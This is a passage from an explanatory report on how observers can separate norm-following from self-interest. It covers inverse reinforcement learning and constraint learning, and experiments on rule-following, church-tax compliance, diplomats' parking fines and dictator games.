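A limit on mistakes does not guarantee that the program finds θ. If the same task keeps coming up, the program can copy the first correction and never err again, without learning why the person acts that way. Copying is fine for an assistant, but an observer who wants to know the motive needs tasks that would expose a wrong explanation.

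In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) tried the same split on a simulated robot arm. They knew the reward for each task, such as closing a drawer, and wanted to learn a "common-sense" reward that applied to every task. In one version, the arm earned this reward for moving at a speed of about 0.8 units. The demonstrators were programs trained on both rewards together.

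Learning the reward from a single task failed. The program moved at the right speed while it was learning the reward, but the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one, and a new program trained on it did not move at the right speed even in the same task. This happened partly because the training method adjusts the reward and the behavior together and does not ensure that the final reward works on its own. Using several versions of one task, such as drawers in different places, produced a reward that worked for new versions of that task but not for other tasks.

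Training on several different tasks raised the correlation to 0.88 in a task the program had not seen. An arm trained with the learned reward moved at a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the demonstrator and 0.32 for an arm that had only the task reward. Learning each task's whole reward without splitting it gave a speed of 0.11, and the arm completed the task only about two thirds of the time. Splitting the reward therefore helped a good deal, but in this setting the demonstrators shared a common reward and the observer knew everything else they wanted.

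### Norms as limits

So far this report has treated norms as something people weigh against their other interests, but many norms look more like limits within which people do as they please. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, surveyed by Liu, Xu and colleagues in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), infers such limits from the behavior of people who respect them. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of finding a constraint that many tasks share, such as the need for cars to steer around an accident wherever they are going.

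Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, assume that a person's task reward is known and calculate what someone who cared only about that reward would do. If the person passes up a more rewarding action, it was probably forbidden. With only one task, this method tends to infer too many prohibitions. A woman who walks around the lawn to a café also avoids the playground and the rose garden, so a program given only her route might infer that all three were off limits. Someone else's trip to the playground would show that the playground was allowed, and other errands would rule out more of the mistaken prohibitions, until only the lawn was left.

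Kim and colleagues calculate that determining a constraint exactly requires as many different demonstrators as there are pairs of states and actions, and each demonstrator must be someone who would have done better without the constraint. The late walker meets this condition, but the person out for a stroll may not. They regard exact recovery as a "red herring" in realistic problems and instead guarantee that the learned behavior earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator's and is nearly as safe. That is a sensible aim for a kitchen robot, but it is less useful for understanding motives, because a wrong constraint can also lead to safe behavior.

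The learned constraint may also include precautions that aren't part of the norm. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods tend to recover both the violations themselves and every state from which a violation has become unavoidable. A fast cyclist keeps away from the edge of the path because she could not stop before reaching the grass. A program that learned from cyclists would forbid the edge to pedestrians too. The paper suggests collecting demonstrations under different dynamics, here from cyclists and pedestrians, and keeping only what all the learned constraints forbid.

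#### How a limit acts like a price

A limit can look exactly like a cost. In an earlier paper than the one on feature weights, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study people who maximize a reward r, with some noise, while keeping the average of a cost Ψ at or below b. Under mild conditions, such a person behaves like someone with no limit and the reward

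r − ξΨ

where ξ, the multiplier, is the price per unit of Ψ that just keeps the person within the limit. If the limit makes no difference to the person, ξ is zero.

Suppose that by custom, people may cut across the lawn now and then, but on no more than a quarter of their trips. Here are four people who observe it, with β = 1:

| Gain from crossing | Crosses without the custom | Crosses with the custom | Price ξ | Gain minus price |
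|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 25% | 25% | 0 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 25% | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 25% | 3.1 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 98% | 25% | 5.1 | −1.1 |

All four cross equally often, so even an observer who knew the custom could infer only that the gain from crossing was at least −1.1. The first person would cross no more often without the custom, while the last would cross almost every time. They share a norm, but it penalizes crossing by a different amount for each of them, so an observer who assumed that everyone had the same norm component would be wrong. Kim and colleagues allow for this by giving the shared constraint a different weight in each task.

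IRL that ignores the limit recovers only the sum in the last column, which predicts behavior poorly in new situations. If a detour made crossing worth 1 unit more, the last three people would still cross on a quarter of trips, because the penalty implied by the limit would also rise by 1. A program that had stored the sum as −1.1 would add 1 to it and predict 48 percent. If the custom died out, the program would still predict 25 percent for people who now crossed on most of their trips.

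Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found the same failure in a simulated grid with 36 cells and two restricted areas. They compared a flexible reward, which could give every cell its own value, with a simpler one that covered only the cells on the boundary, where the true rewards were. When they ignored the restrictions, the flexible reward fitted better during training, with a loss of 0.01 compared with 0.10. Once they lifted the restrictions, its loss rose to 0.59, while the simpler reward's rose to 0.29. When they took the restrictions into account, the loss after lifting them was only 0.002 for the flexible reward and practically zero for the simpler one.

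But in that experiment, the observer knew the restrictions and had to find the reward, while Kim and colleagues faced the reverse problem. An observer of real people may know neither. If a walker seldom crosses the lawn, the observer could then explain it by a weak desire to cross or by a strong desire and a strict limit.

### Shared interests and divided groups

Anything common to all the people or tasks ends up in the shared part, whether or not it is a norm. Amin and colleagues say that their shared part, θ, includes a person's health and finances as well as moral and legal principles. Someone who never breaks a plate, whether cooking or cleaning, may respect other people's property or may just not want to buy new plates. Comparing more kitchen tasks won't show which, because broken plates cost money in all of them.

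An observer can also miss a norm that exists. A norm that applies to only one task, such as whispering in a library, won't show up in the behavior common to all of a person's tasks. A norm that applies to only some people can disappear when an observer pools them with others. In some old colleges, fellows may walk on the grass and students may not. Suppose nine out of ten students avoid the lawn, and four out of ten fellows do. With the probabilities used earlier, the students' behavior favors a norm by about 250 to one, and the fellows' behavior counts against one by about 1,800 to one. An observer who pooled all twenty people would find the evidence about seven to one against a norm, and would miss the rule the students were following.

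The research questions in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) include how to tell an individual's norms from a society's and whether sub-communities can be detected at all. Grouping people by behavior is risky because, in any crowd, those who happened to avoid the lawn would look like a community with a norm against crossing it. The observer needs some other sign of who belongs together, such as the gowns that fellows wear. Even then, if the fellows' rooms were across the lawn, fellows would gain more than others from crossing it, and the two groups might behave differently without any norm.

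## Changing the payoff from breaking the norm and the chance of a penalty

If a train company withdraws its inspectors, riders who don't pay are less likely to be penalized. An observer can use a rider's response to separate norm-following from self-interest, provided that the change affects the rider's self-interest but not the norm.

In the ticket example, the log odds of buying at an inspection rate p are β(n + 60p − 3). Let L1 be the log odds when inspectors come on 10 percent of trips, and L0 the log odds when they never come:

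L1 = β(n + 3)

L0 = β(n − 3)

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

β = (L1 − L0) / 6

n = 3(L1 + L0) / (L1 − L0)

Suppose the rider buys a ticket on 88 percent of trips at the first rate and 40 percent at the second. Then L1 is about 2 and L0 about −0.4, which gives a β of about 0.4 and an n of about 2. A rider with the same 88 percent record who cared only about money would have dropped to 12 percent at the second rate. With 100 observed trips at each rate, the standard error of n would be about 0.44, so the observer could be fairly confident that this rider cares about the norm, but not confident about how much.

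### What the calculation assumes

The solution depends on an exclusion restriction, which here means that the inspection rate changes the expected fine and nothing else. The rider's n and β must be the same at both rates, and the rider must know what the rates are. The two percentages can't test this assumption, because the calculation has already used both of them to find the two unknowns. All the explanations in this table fit them:

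| Explanation | β | Buys at 0% inspection | Buys at 5% | Buys at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The norm is worth 2 at every rate | 0.4 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| The norm is worth 0, but the rider believes inspection is 3.3 points likelier than it is | 0.4 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| The norm is worth 2.4 without inspectors and 0 as soon as there are any | 0.67 | 40% | 50% | 88% |
| The norm fades evenly, from 2.4 at 0% to 0 at 10% | 0.67 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
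| The rider pays without thinking on 28% of trips and otherwise considers only money | 0.54 | 40% | 64% | 88% |

The second rider is the worried egoist again, whose mistaken belief leads to behavior that looks like norm-following at every inspection rate. The third and fourth riders feel obliged to pay when the company trusts them, but once it starts checking, they see enforcing the fine as the company's job.

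A third inspection rate helps with some of these. At 5 percent, a rider whose norm vanishes once there is any chance of inspection would buy on half of trips, and a rider with a constant norm on 69 percent. But adding a third rate can't distinguish a constant norm from one that fades evenly as the inspection rate rises. The log odds of buying are 0.67(2.4 − 24p + 60p − 3) for the rider with the fading norm and 0.4(2 + 60p − 3) for the rider with the constant norm. Both come to 24p − 0.4, so the two riders behave identically at every rate up to 10 percent.

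The observer can still learn something about how much the norm matters when there are no inspectors. If n1 is the norm's value at 10 percent inspection and n0 its value at zero, the two percentages imply that n0 = 2.4 − 0.2 n1, so even a large error in n1 changes n0 only slightly. The rider buys on nearly half of trips when there are no inspectors, so the norm must be worth almost as much as the fare. If the rider bought on exactly half of them, n0 would be 3, regardless of β and of how inspections affected the norm.

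The company could therefore measure the norm without penalties by withdrawing the inspectors and lowering the fare until the rider bought a ticket half the time. For the rider with a constant norm, that would happen at a fare of 2, which is the value of the norm. The method needs no estimate of β, but it requires the exclusion restriction that the fare doesn't affect the norm, which may fail because people may feel more obliged to pay a fare they consider fair. It would also wrongly attribute a norm of 2 to the worried egoist, who would still expect to lose 2 units to inspectors who were no longer there.

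The percentages are also ambiguous when they come from a crowd. If 88 percent of riders buy at one rate and 40 percent at the other, the riders may all be alike and choose noisily. Or each may be perfectly consistent, with 40 percent of them valuing the norm at more than 3 and another 48 percent at between −3 and 3. In the second case, β measures how much riders differ from each other. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to watch the same people more than once.

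### Following a pointless rule

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tried to remove every ordinary reason to obey a rule and see how much obedience was left. They ran four series of experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them Americans working on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Their CRISP framework explains conformity (C) by four motives: respect for the rule itself (R), incentives such as pay and penalties (I), expectations about what others do and approve of (S), and social preferences, or concern for other people's outcomes (P). Incentives correspond to the selfish component, respect and expectations belong to the norm component, and social preferences fit into neither.

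In the main task, a participant moves a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then over a finish line. Participants start with 20 units, worth one dollar in total, and lose one unit per second. The light turns green after 12 seconds. Participants read that moving faster earns more, and then that "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green." Each participant acts alone and anonymously, and jumping the light carries no penalty and harms nobody. According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, those who waited typically earned 35 cents, and those who jumped the light earned 85.

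Seventy percent of participants waited at the traffic light. The share fell to 58 percent when the researchers made people work out beforehand what they would earn by waiting and by jumping the light, so some of the original obedience came from people who had not thought about the money. In a more abstract version with no traffic light, 60 percent obeyed, as did 60 percent of a small group of students in a laboratory in Nottingham. On average, participants gave up 48 percent of what they could have earned, compared with about 28 percent in experiments where people can give money to a stranger and 75 percent in experiments where people can profit by lying.

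When the researchers repeated the task on Mechanical Turk in 2021 with 381 people, only 25 percent obeyed, far below the original rate. They distrust this figure because 60 percent of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40 percent said they had done the task before. Those seem fair reasons to set it aside, though even participants new to the task obeyed only 32 percent of the time. In a separate study with another colleague, Molleman and Nosenzo found that 58 percent of Americans recruited elsewhere obeyed, and a doctoral researcher at Nottingham found 55 percent among Swedes. The original result therefore probably doesn't depend on one pool of workers.

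#### Whether people obey regardless of others

Because incentives favored breaking the rule and waiting neither helped nor harmed anyone else, under CRISP only respect for the rule and social expectations can explain why people waited. To separate these two explanations, Gächter and colleagues asked new participants what they would do in five scenarios, ranging from almost nobody else obeying the rule to almost everybody obeying it. One scenario matched what others had actually done, and each participant's answer to that scenario determined their pay. A second group answered the same question for scenarios that varied how many others disapproved of jumping the light.

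| Participants who | Told how many others obey | Told how many others disapprove of jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed in the lowest scenario (0–20%) | 29% | 35% |
| Obeyed in the highest scenario (81–100%) | 56% | 56% |
| Obeyed in all five | 20% | 19% |
| Obeyed in none | 34% | 29% |
| Obeyed only above some threshold | 31% | 30% |
| Answered in no consistent direction | 15% | 22% |

Gächter and colleagues combine these answers with a later repetition to estimate that about 23 percent of people obey unconditionally, which they treat as a lower bound on respect for rules. The people with a threshold fit Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, since whether they prefer to obey depends on what they expect of others.

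Careless answers could inflate the unconditional group. Someone who answered at random would obey in all five scenarios one time in 32 and give an inconsistent pattern 26 times in 32. Even if random answers explained every inconsistent pattern, they would add less than one percentage point to the unconditional group. People who gave the same answer five times to save effort could add more, but they could also enlarge the group that never obeyed.

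In another series, participants did the task a second time while watching recorded movements of one to six earlier participants. Without peers to watch, 77 percent obeyed the rule on this second attempt. Watching peers who all obeyed made little difference. In groups of two or more peers, a single rule-breaker lowered obedience by about eight percentage points. Obedience fell to 55 percent when all six peers broke the rule.

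This reverses the experiment with the inspectors, because the peers' behavior changes the participant's expectations while the payoffs stay the same. But it has a similar weakness, since someone who suspected a hidden penalty might have been reassured by seeing six people jump the light without being penalized.

#### Adding a victim and a penalty

The last series added other motives one at a time. First, jumping the light canceled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Then the researchers also gave rule-breakers a chance of losing all their earnings in a computer inspection, 10 percent for one group and 90 percent for another. The selfish gain in this table is based on the typical earnings of 35 and 85 cents.

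| Condition | Selfish gain from waiting | Waited | Would wait unconditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | −50 cents | 55% | 26% |
| Rule and donation | −50 cents | 61% | 39% |
| Rule, donation, 10% inspection | −41.5 cents | 62% | 41% |
| Rule, donation, 90% inspection | 26.5 cents | 78% | 57% |

The weak penalty had almost no effect, but the strong one raised obedience by 16 percentage points. More people obeyed the bare rule, against their interest, than changed their behavior because of the strong penalty. Gächter and colleagues conclude that penalties and concern for others increase obedience but may not be necessary for much of it.

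They did not estimate a value for the norm, but the two-rate method can be applied to their percentages. Comparing no inspection with 90 percent inspection gives a β of about 0.01 for each cent of money, and a combined value of about 95 cents for following the rule and saving the donation. These values predict that 63 percent would wait at 10 percent inspection, close to the actual 62 percent. If β was the same without the donation, following the rule was worth about 68 cents and saving the donation about 27 cents.

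These values should not be taken literally, since ninety-five cents is more than most participants could earn by jumping the light. The estimate is so high because a change of 76.5 cents in the selfish payoff moved behavior very little, which the formula can fit only with a low β and a strong norm. Participants who ignored the money would have had the same effect on the percentages. Twenty-two percent of people jumped the light even when this would probably cost them all their earnings. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some were gambling on escaping inspection and that others expected few people to obey. About 6 percent broke the rule whatever they were told about others, perhaps out of defiance.

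These percentages also come from comparing different groups of people, so they can't be used to work out how much each motive influenced any one person. Gächter and colleagues recommend experiments in which the same people go through all the conditions.

### Respect for the rule or for the experimenter

The rule in these experiments came from the researchers, who were also paying the participants. People may have waited because they respect rules, or because they wanted to do what the experimenter seemed to want. Psychologists and economists usually treat this second motive, called an experimenter-demand effect, as a flaw. Gächter and colleagues argue that it is the subject of their study, since every rule is a demand that somebody act in a certain way.

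In *Norms as obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) similarly argue that an experimenter can stand in for a legal authority because an experimenter, like a government, sets the terms on which people interact and knows more than they do. In their experiment, one person chose between payments to themselves and another person, without at first knowing what the other would receive. Some participants got no instruction about what to choose, while others were told to choose what was better for themselves or what was worse.

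People mostly followed the instruction in both cases. They also became less interested in finding out how their choice would affect the other person, even when finding out was free. Hoeft and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that a legal rule is an exclusionary reason, meaning that a person who accepts it stops weighing the other reasons for and against the act, rather than weighing the rule alongside them.

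If Raz is right about some people, adding R_norm to R_self misdescribes them. They resemble the last rider in the table of explanations, who pays without thinking on some trips and considers only money on the others. A penalty would have no effect on the first kind of trip. With a 5 percent chance of inspection, this rider buys a ticket on 64 percent of trips and the rider with a constant norm buys one on 69 percent, so an observer would need a lot of data to tell them apart.

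The argument that demand is part of any rule is reasonable for laws and an employer's instructions, but less convincing for social norms, which often have no author to please. The workers on Mechanical Turk also had a material reason to please the experimenter, because they needed good approval ratings to get more work. Students in Nottingham behaved similarly, so the need for good ratings probably doesn't explain most of the obedience. But the experimenter knew who those students were, which gave them other reasons to make a good impression.

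The scenarios about other people's behavior provide better evidence. Someone who only wanted to please the experimenter would have little reason to care how many others waited, yet many participants did care. But this evidence doesn't help explain the people who waited in every scenario. Gächter and colleagues use them to measure intrinsic respect for rules, but someone who always did what the experimenter asked would also wait in every scenario. Having a fellow participant state the rule, or letting a rule develop within a group, would help separate respect for rules from the wish to please the experimenter.

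### A tax that nobody enforced

A field experiment in Germany avoids this problem because the rule existed long before the study. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, studied a local tax that a Protestant church district in Bavaria collects from its members, who owe between 5 and 100 euros a year, depending on their income. The tax is legally binding, and the church may check payments against members' income tax records, but it had never done so. The researchers had access to those records, so they knew what each person owed.

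About 20 percent of members paid at least the full amount, although they faced no penalty for not paying. *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary of the experiment by J-PAL, a research network that runs field trials, reports that 92 percent of the others paid nothing. The equivalent in the ticket example is watching many riders on a line that has never had inspectors.

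In 2012 the researchers randomly assigned 35,603 taxpayers to receive the usual letter or one of 12 simpler ones, most of which had an extra paragraph. One letter stated that the church would not check payments. Three announced audit probabilities of up to 50 percent. Another announced a 50 percent chance of an audit for anyone who paid 10 euros or less, and no audits for anyone who paid more.

The church's letter announcing that there would be no audits directly tests for the worried egoist, who pays because he wrongly fears an audit. Such people should have stopped paying after they got the letter. The letter had only a small effect, so mistaken fear probably does not explain much of the original compliance, assuming people believed the letter.

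The audit announcements led many former evaders to pay, especially the letter with the 10-euro threshold, but had no significant effect on people who had been paying more than they owed. Dwenger and colleagues' theory predicts this, because a penalty for underpaying doesn't affect someone who has no wish to underpay. Just simplifying the letter increased evaders' payments by 43 percent, according to J-PAL, so some of the evasion was due to confusion or inattention rather than a weak norm.

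#### Why exact payment is evidence of duty

Members could also pay more than they owed, which the church welcomed as a donation. Those who paid may therefore have wanted to support their parish without feeling any obligation to pay a tax. To separate these motives, Dwenger and colleagues looked at how many people paid exactly what they owed.

Let m be the value a person places on paying one more euro, compared with keeping it. In the model in their online appendix, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2015) show that an evader with smooth preferences keeps paying until

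m = 1 − p(1 + θ)

where p is the chance of an audit and θ the penalty on each euro of unpaid tax. Once the full tax is paid, an audit no longer matters, so a donor keeps paying until m = 1. With p = 0.1 and θ = 1, anyone whose m lies between 0.8 and 1 at the amount owed will pay exactly that amount. The extra euro is worth paying to avoid the risk, but not as a gift.

With no audits, p is zero and both conditions become m = 1, so people with smooth preferences have no special reason to pay exactly the amount owed. But in the years without audits, payments clustered sharply at that amount, which suggests that preferences themselves change there. Dwenger and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a duty to comply with the law, and argue that guilt or a wish to support the parish would have produced different patterns.

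The clustering is good evidence that the amount owed mattered to people. It is slightly weaker evidence that they gave out of duty, because the church's letter listed the amounts, and donors unsure how much to give might have taken the listed amount as a suggestion.

#### Other taxpayers, and diplomats

Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) told small firms in a middle-income country that their chance of a payroll tax audit was 1, 10, 40 or 60 percent, and sent other firms moral appeals about what the taxes paid for. Both increased the tax that firms paid, but the increase from a high audit probability was 50 percent larger than the increase from the appeals. In the church experiment, by contrast, moral appeals and information about others' payments had only weak effects.

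Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied unpaid parking fines among United Nations diplomats in New York before and after the city could enforce them. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity prevented the city from making diplomats pay. Diplomats from countries that rank as more corrupt in surveys left significantly more fines unpaid. In 2002 the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic license plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98 percent.

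The differences between countries in unpaid parking violations before 2002 suggest that diplomats brought norms with them from home. But immunity in New York did not protect them from their own governments. A diplomat from a country with little corruption may have paid because a scandal would have damaged their career. If so, the differences between countries partly reflect differences in penalties. The fall in unpaid violations after 2002 shows that penalties worked. It does not show that norms had been weak everywhere, because diplomats who already paid their fines could not contribute to it. The fall also combines two kinds of compliance, since unpaid violations decrease both when diplomats park legally and when they park illegally and pay the fine.

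### When a penalty changes the norm

The best-known challenge to the exclusion restriction comes from a study of day-care centers in Israel. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay after closing time. When some centers introduced a small fine, late pickups rose and settled at nearly twice their former rate. They stayed high after the centers dropped the fine.

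If the fine had only made lateness more expensive, fewer parents should have been late. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to come on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. For this to increase lateness, the norm component must have fallen by more than the expected fine.

An observer who applied the two-rate method to these parents would get a negative β, as if the parents preferred worse options, and would realize that something was wrong. With a smaller effect, the observer would have no such sign of error. In the table of explanations, the norm that fades with inspection loses 2.4 units while the expected fine rises by 6, so compliance still rises and the method gives a plausible β of 0.4.

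Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve the norm. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the center would refuse to keep their child. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. Parents would then have had less self-interested reason to be on time, even though the center had added a penalty, and they would still have remembered what they had learned after the fine ended. The day-care results show that the exclusion restriction can fail, but they do not show whether it failed because the norm changed or because parents' beliefs did.

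Later evidence on whether incentives weaken other motives is mixed. In 2014 Dwenger and colleagues noted that some field studies had found this effect and several recent ones had not. In the published article on their experiment, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) report no such effect. Their evidence includes people who had already been paying in full or more. The threat of an audit gave these people no new reason to pay, so their payments should have fallen if it had weakened their sense of duty.

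This check is useful because it tests for a change in the norm among people whose material interest hasn't changed. But it may not apply to evaders. A threat could have destroyed whatever sense of duty they had, and they would still have paid more because they feared an audit.

The rewards in the same experiment had a different effect. Some letters offered people who paid their taxes a small chance of a prize or public recognition. According to J-PAL, former evaders became 1.3 percent more likely to evade, while donors gave more. The chance of winning was too small to affect anyone's finances much. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that the offer made the tax seem voluntary, which encouraged donors and gave evaders an excuse.

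Researchers can also change how people understand an obligation without changing any penalty. *Do norms on contribution behavior affect intrinsic motivation?* (2016) describes a levy that the Catholic Church in Germany collects as a donation, although it is legally a tax. In a randomized experiment, the effect of telling people that it was a tax depended on their motives for contributing.

Gächter and colleagues measured some of these changes directly by asking separate groups how socially appropriate it was to jump the light and how many people would wait. Adding inspections did not significantly change the ratings of appropriateness, but with a 90 percent chance of inspection, estimates of how many people would wait were about 9 percentage points higher than with the donation alone.

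This matters because many participants were more willing to obey when they expected others to. The penalty therefore worked partly through the norm, which it was not supposed to affect. This effect was probably small. In the same series of experiments, each additional 10 points of expected obedience raised a participant's own obedience by roughly 2 points, so the change in expectations would account for about 2 of the 16 points that the strong penalty added. The change in expectations could account for far more in a town where people had stopped paying because they thought nobody else paid.

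## Measuring the norm separately and telling it from concern for others

People who give up money when nobody would penalize them for keeping it must want something besides their own material gain. But they may not be following a norm. The Bavarian church members may have wanted to support their parish, and a rider may buy a ticket because she likes living in a city with good trains. An observer who subtracts self-interest from the total motive and calls the rest the norm component will count all of this concern for others as norm-following.

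Economists have tried to avoid this mistake by measuring the norm separately from the behavior. They ask one group of people what would be appropriate in a situation, then use the answers to explain how another group behaves in the same situation.

### Paying people to agree about the norm

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, define a social norm as a shared judgment of how appropriate each available action is. They write this judgment as N(a), a number between −1 for very inappropriate actions and 1 for very appropriate ones. The value of action a to a person is then

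u(a) = w_self π(a) + w_norm N(a)

where π(a) is the money the action brings that person. The observer no longer has to guess how strongly the norm applies in each situation, as with the rider whose obligation might or might not double on a long trip. The ratings supply N(a), and only the two weights have to come from people's choices.

To obtain the ratings, Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan. Each read about a choice and rated every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then drew one action at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. This gave people with unusual moral views a reason to report the rating they expected from others instead of their own. The raters could also have matched by all choosing the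 first box in every row, but the norm was the obvious thing to agree on.

### Two games with the same outcomes

The choices came from the dictator game, in which one person divides money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and can give away any whole number of dollars. In a "bully" version, both people start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The same eleven final divisions are possible in both games, so anyone who cares only about the final division should choose the same one in both, whether they are selfish, generous or keen on equality.

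The raters, each of whom saw only one version, did not judge the divisions alike:

| Dictator ends up with | Rating in the standard game | Rating in the bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Taking money seemed worse than failing to give it, especially for the divisions in the middle. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more dictators would split the money equally in the bully game, and that those who didn't would be more likely to take everything. They tested this on 106 other students, who moved real dollar bills between envelopes in private. This table compares the students' choices with those that the formula implies, using the estimated weights of 0.656 per dollar and 1.858 on the rating:

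| Other person receives | Standard game | Formula | Bully game | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| $1 to $4 | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| $5 | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| More than $5 | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Both predictions were right, though the formula understates how much behavior changed. The weights imply that people would give up $5.66 (2 × 1.858 / 0.656) to do something very appropriate instead of very inappropriate.

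That price probably includes some concern for the other person. Within each game, the less appropriate actions are mostly those that leave the other person with less, so a formula with no term for the other person's money will credit some ordinary kindness to the norm. Comparing the same divisions across the two games avoids this. Let F be everything a person cares about in the final amounts, selfish or not. For two divisions a and b,

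log(P(a) / P(b)) = F(a) − F(b) + w_norm (N(a) − N(b))

Switching games changes only the ratings, so F drops out of the comparison. If we treat giving $1 to $4 as one option, the log odds of choosing an equal split over that option rise by about 1.3 from the standard game to the bully game, while the gap in average ratings grows by 0.28. This gives a w_norm of about 4.6. The standard error is about 2, so the difference from 1.858 may be due to chance, but concern for final outcomes could not have produced this estimate.

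The difference in behavior between the two games could still reflect concern about changes in what the other person has. A dictator may feel worse about taking a dollar from somebody than about not giving one, just as people often mind a loss more than a missed gain. Such a person would behave differently in the games without thinking about norms, and the raters might have disapproved of taking for the same reason.

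Krupka and Weber also applied the method to two earlier experiments. One gave almost the same price for appropriate behavior, $5.68. The other, in which dictators divided $5 instead of $10, gave only $2.67, and the weights from the larger games predicted too much fairness there. The price therefore seems to depend on the stakes, and an observer shouldn't expect it to hold at different stakes, such as those of a tax bill.

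### Putting altruism and the norm in one model

Carpenter and Robbett (2022), in *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, added the missing term. In their model, a person who gets x while another person gets y has the value

u = (1 − a)x + ay + cN

where a is the weight on the other person's payoff and c the weight on appropriateness. The weight a can differ depending on whether the person is ahead of the other or behind. Online participants made 45 choices between two allocations, and a different group rated the options using Krupka and Weber's method.

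When the model left out the ratings, the average participant seemed willing to give up about 52 cents to bring a worse-off person an extra dollar. When the model included them, this fell to about 32 cents. The norm therefore accounted for more than a third of what looked like concern for the worse-off, but most of that apparent concern remained.

Participants differed sharply in ways the average does not show. In the main condition, just over half were strong altruists. Their concern for others stayed about the same when the ratings were added to the model, and the ratings did not significantly affect their choices. Another 42 percent had looked like moderate altruists, but once the ratings were included, their concern for worse-off people disappeared and the ratings strongly affected their choices. Carpenter and Robbett renamed them norm followers, although they still gave some weight to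 people better off than themselves. The remaining 6 percent disliked being worse off than others.

Norm-following is hard to separate from concern for others because the two usually go together, and the raters strongly approved of helping someone worse off. For the average participant in the main condition, adding the ratings improved the model's fit so little that the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters heavily, favored leaving them out. The evidence for norm followers comes mainly from allowing participants to differ in the model.

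Carpenter and Robbett tested whether all the participants might have been following the norm as they saw it, with the apparent altruists just having a more generous idea of what it required. They simulated participants who always chose the option they had rated as more appropriate. Without the ratings in the model, the simulated participants put a weight of 0.98 on the payoff of someone worse off, compared with 0.34 for the real ones. That rules out the possibility that everyone simply followed their own idea of the norm, regardless of money. But people who weighed their idea of the norm against the cost would have given less than the simulated participants, and could resemble the real ones much more closely.

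### Personal norms

To study people like that, researchers need each person's own view of what is right. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, call this view a personal norm. Unlike a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, it does not depend on what others do or expect. Their formula has three weights:

u(a) = w_self π(a) + w_social S(a) + w_personal P(a)

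S(a) is how appropriate a person thinks society finds the action, and P(a) is how appropriate they find it themselves. Researchers asked 250 people in Cologne for both ratings online and paid them for matching other people's S(a) ratings. About four weeks later, the same people came to a laboratory and played the games they had rated, without having known they would. The games were a dictator game, a version of it that taxed gifts at 40 percent, an ultimatum game, and a game in which people could pay to punish someone else's stinginess. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

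The two ratings were strongly correlated (coefficients between 0.65 and 0.76), but people rated the same action differently on the two scales about half the time, which was enough to estimate separate weights. When choices were private, the weights were 0.44 for each euro, 0.51 for the social norm and 0.93 for the personal norm. People would therefore have paid about €2.30 to move from the least to the most socially appropriate action, and about €4.20 to move from the least to the most appropriate action in their own view.

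Other participants learned beforehand that they would have to stand up, say their first name and read out their choices. For them, the weight on the social norm was about three times as large, while the weight on the personal norm hardly changed. The increase came from the two dictator games, and the other two games showed no significant change. At least some of the social norm's influence thus depends on an audience, and that part fits poorly into a norm component meant to capture concern for compliance itself. The personal norm fits better, but an observer who assumes that it matches the social norm will misjudge a rider who knows that society expects her to pay but privately thinks the fare is grossly unfair.

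### Whether rule-followers are more generous

One can also measure a person's willingness to follow rules instead of measuring the norm. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, gave people a rule that cost them money to follow and helped nobody. The idea is that someone who gives up money to follow a pointless rule should also follow norms of fairness, even if they don't care about the people who benefit. The traffic-light task that Gächter and colleagues used is a simplified version of this task.

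Their model makes this precise. Suppose a dictator divides a pie of size 2, keeps x, and recognizes a norm of sharing equally. The dictator's utility is

U(x) = x − φ g(|x − 1|)

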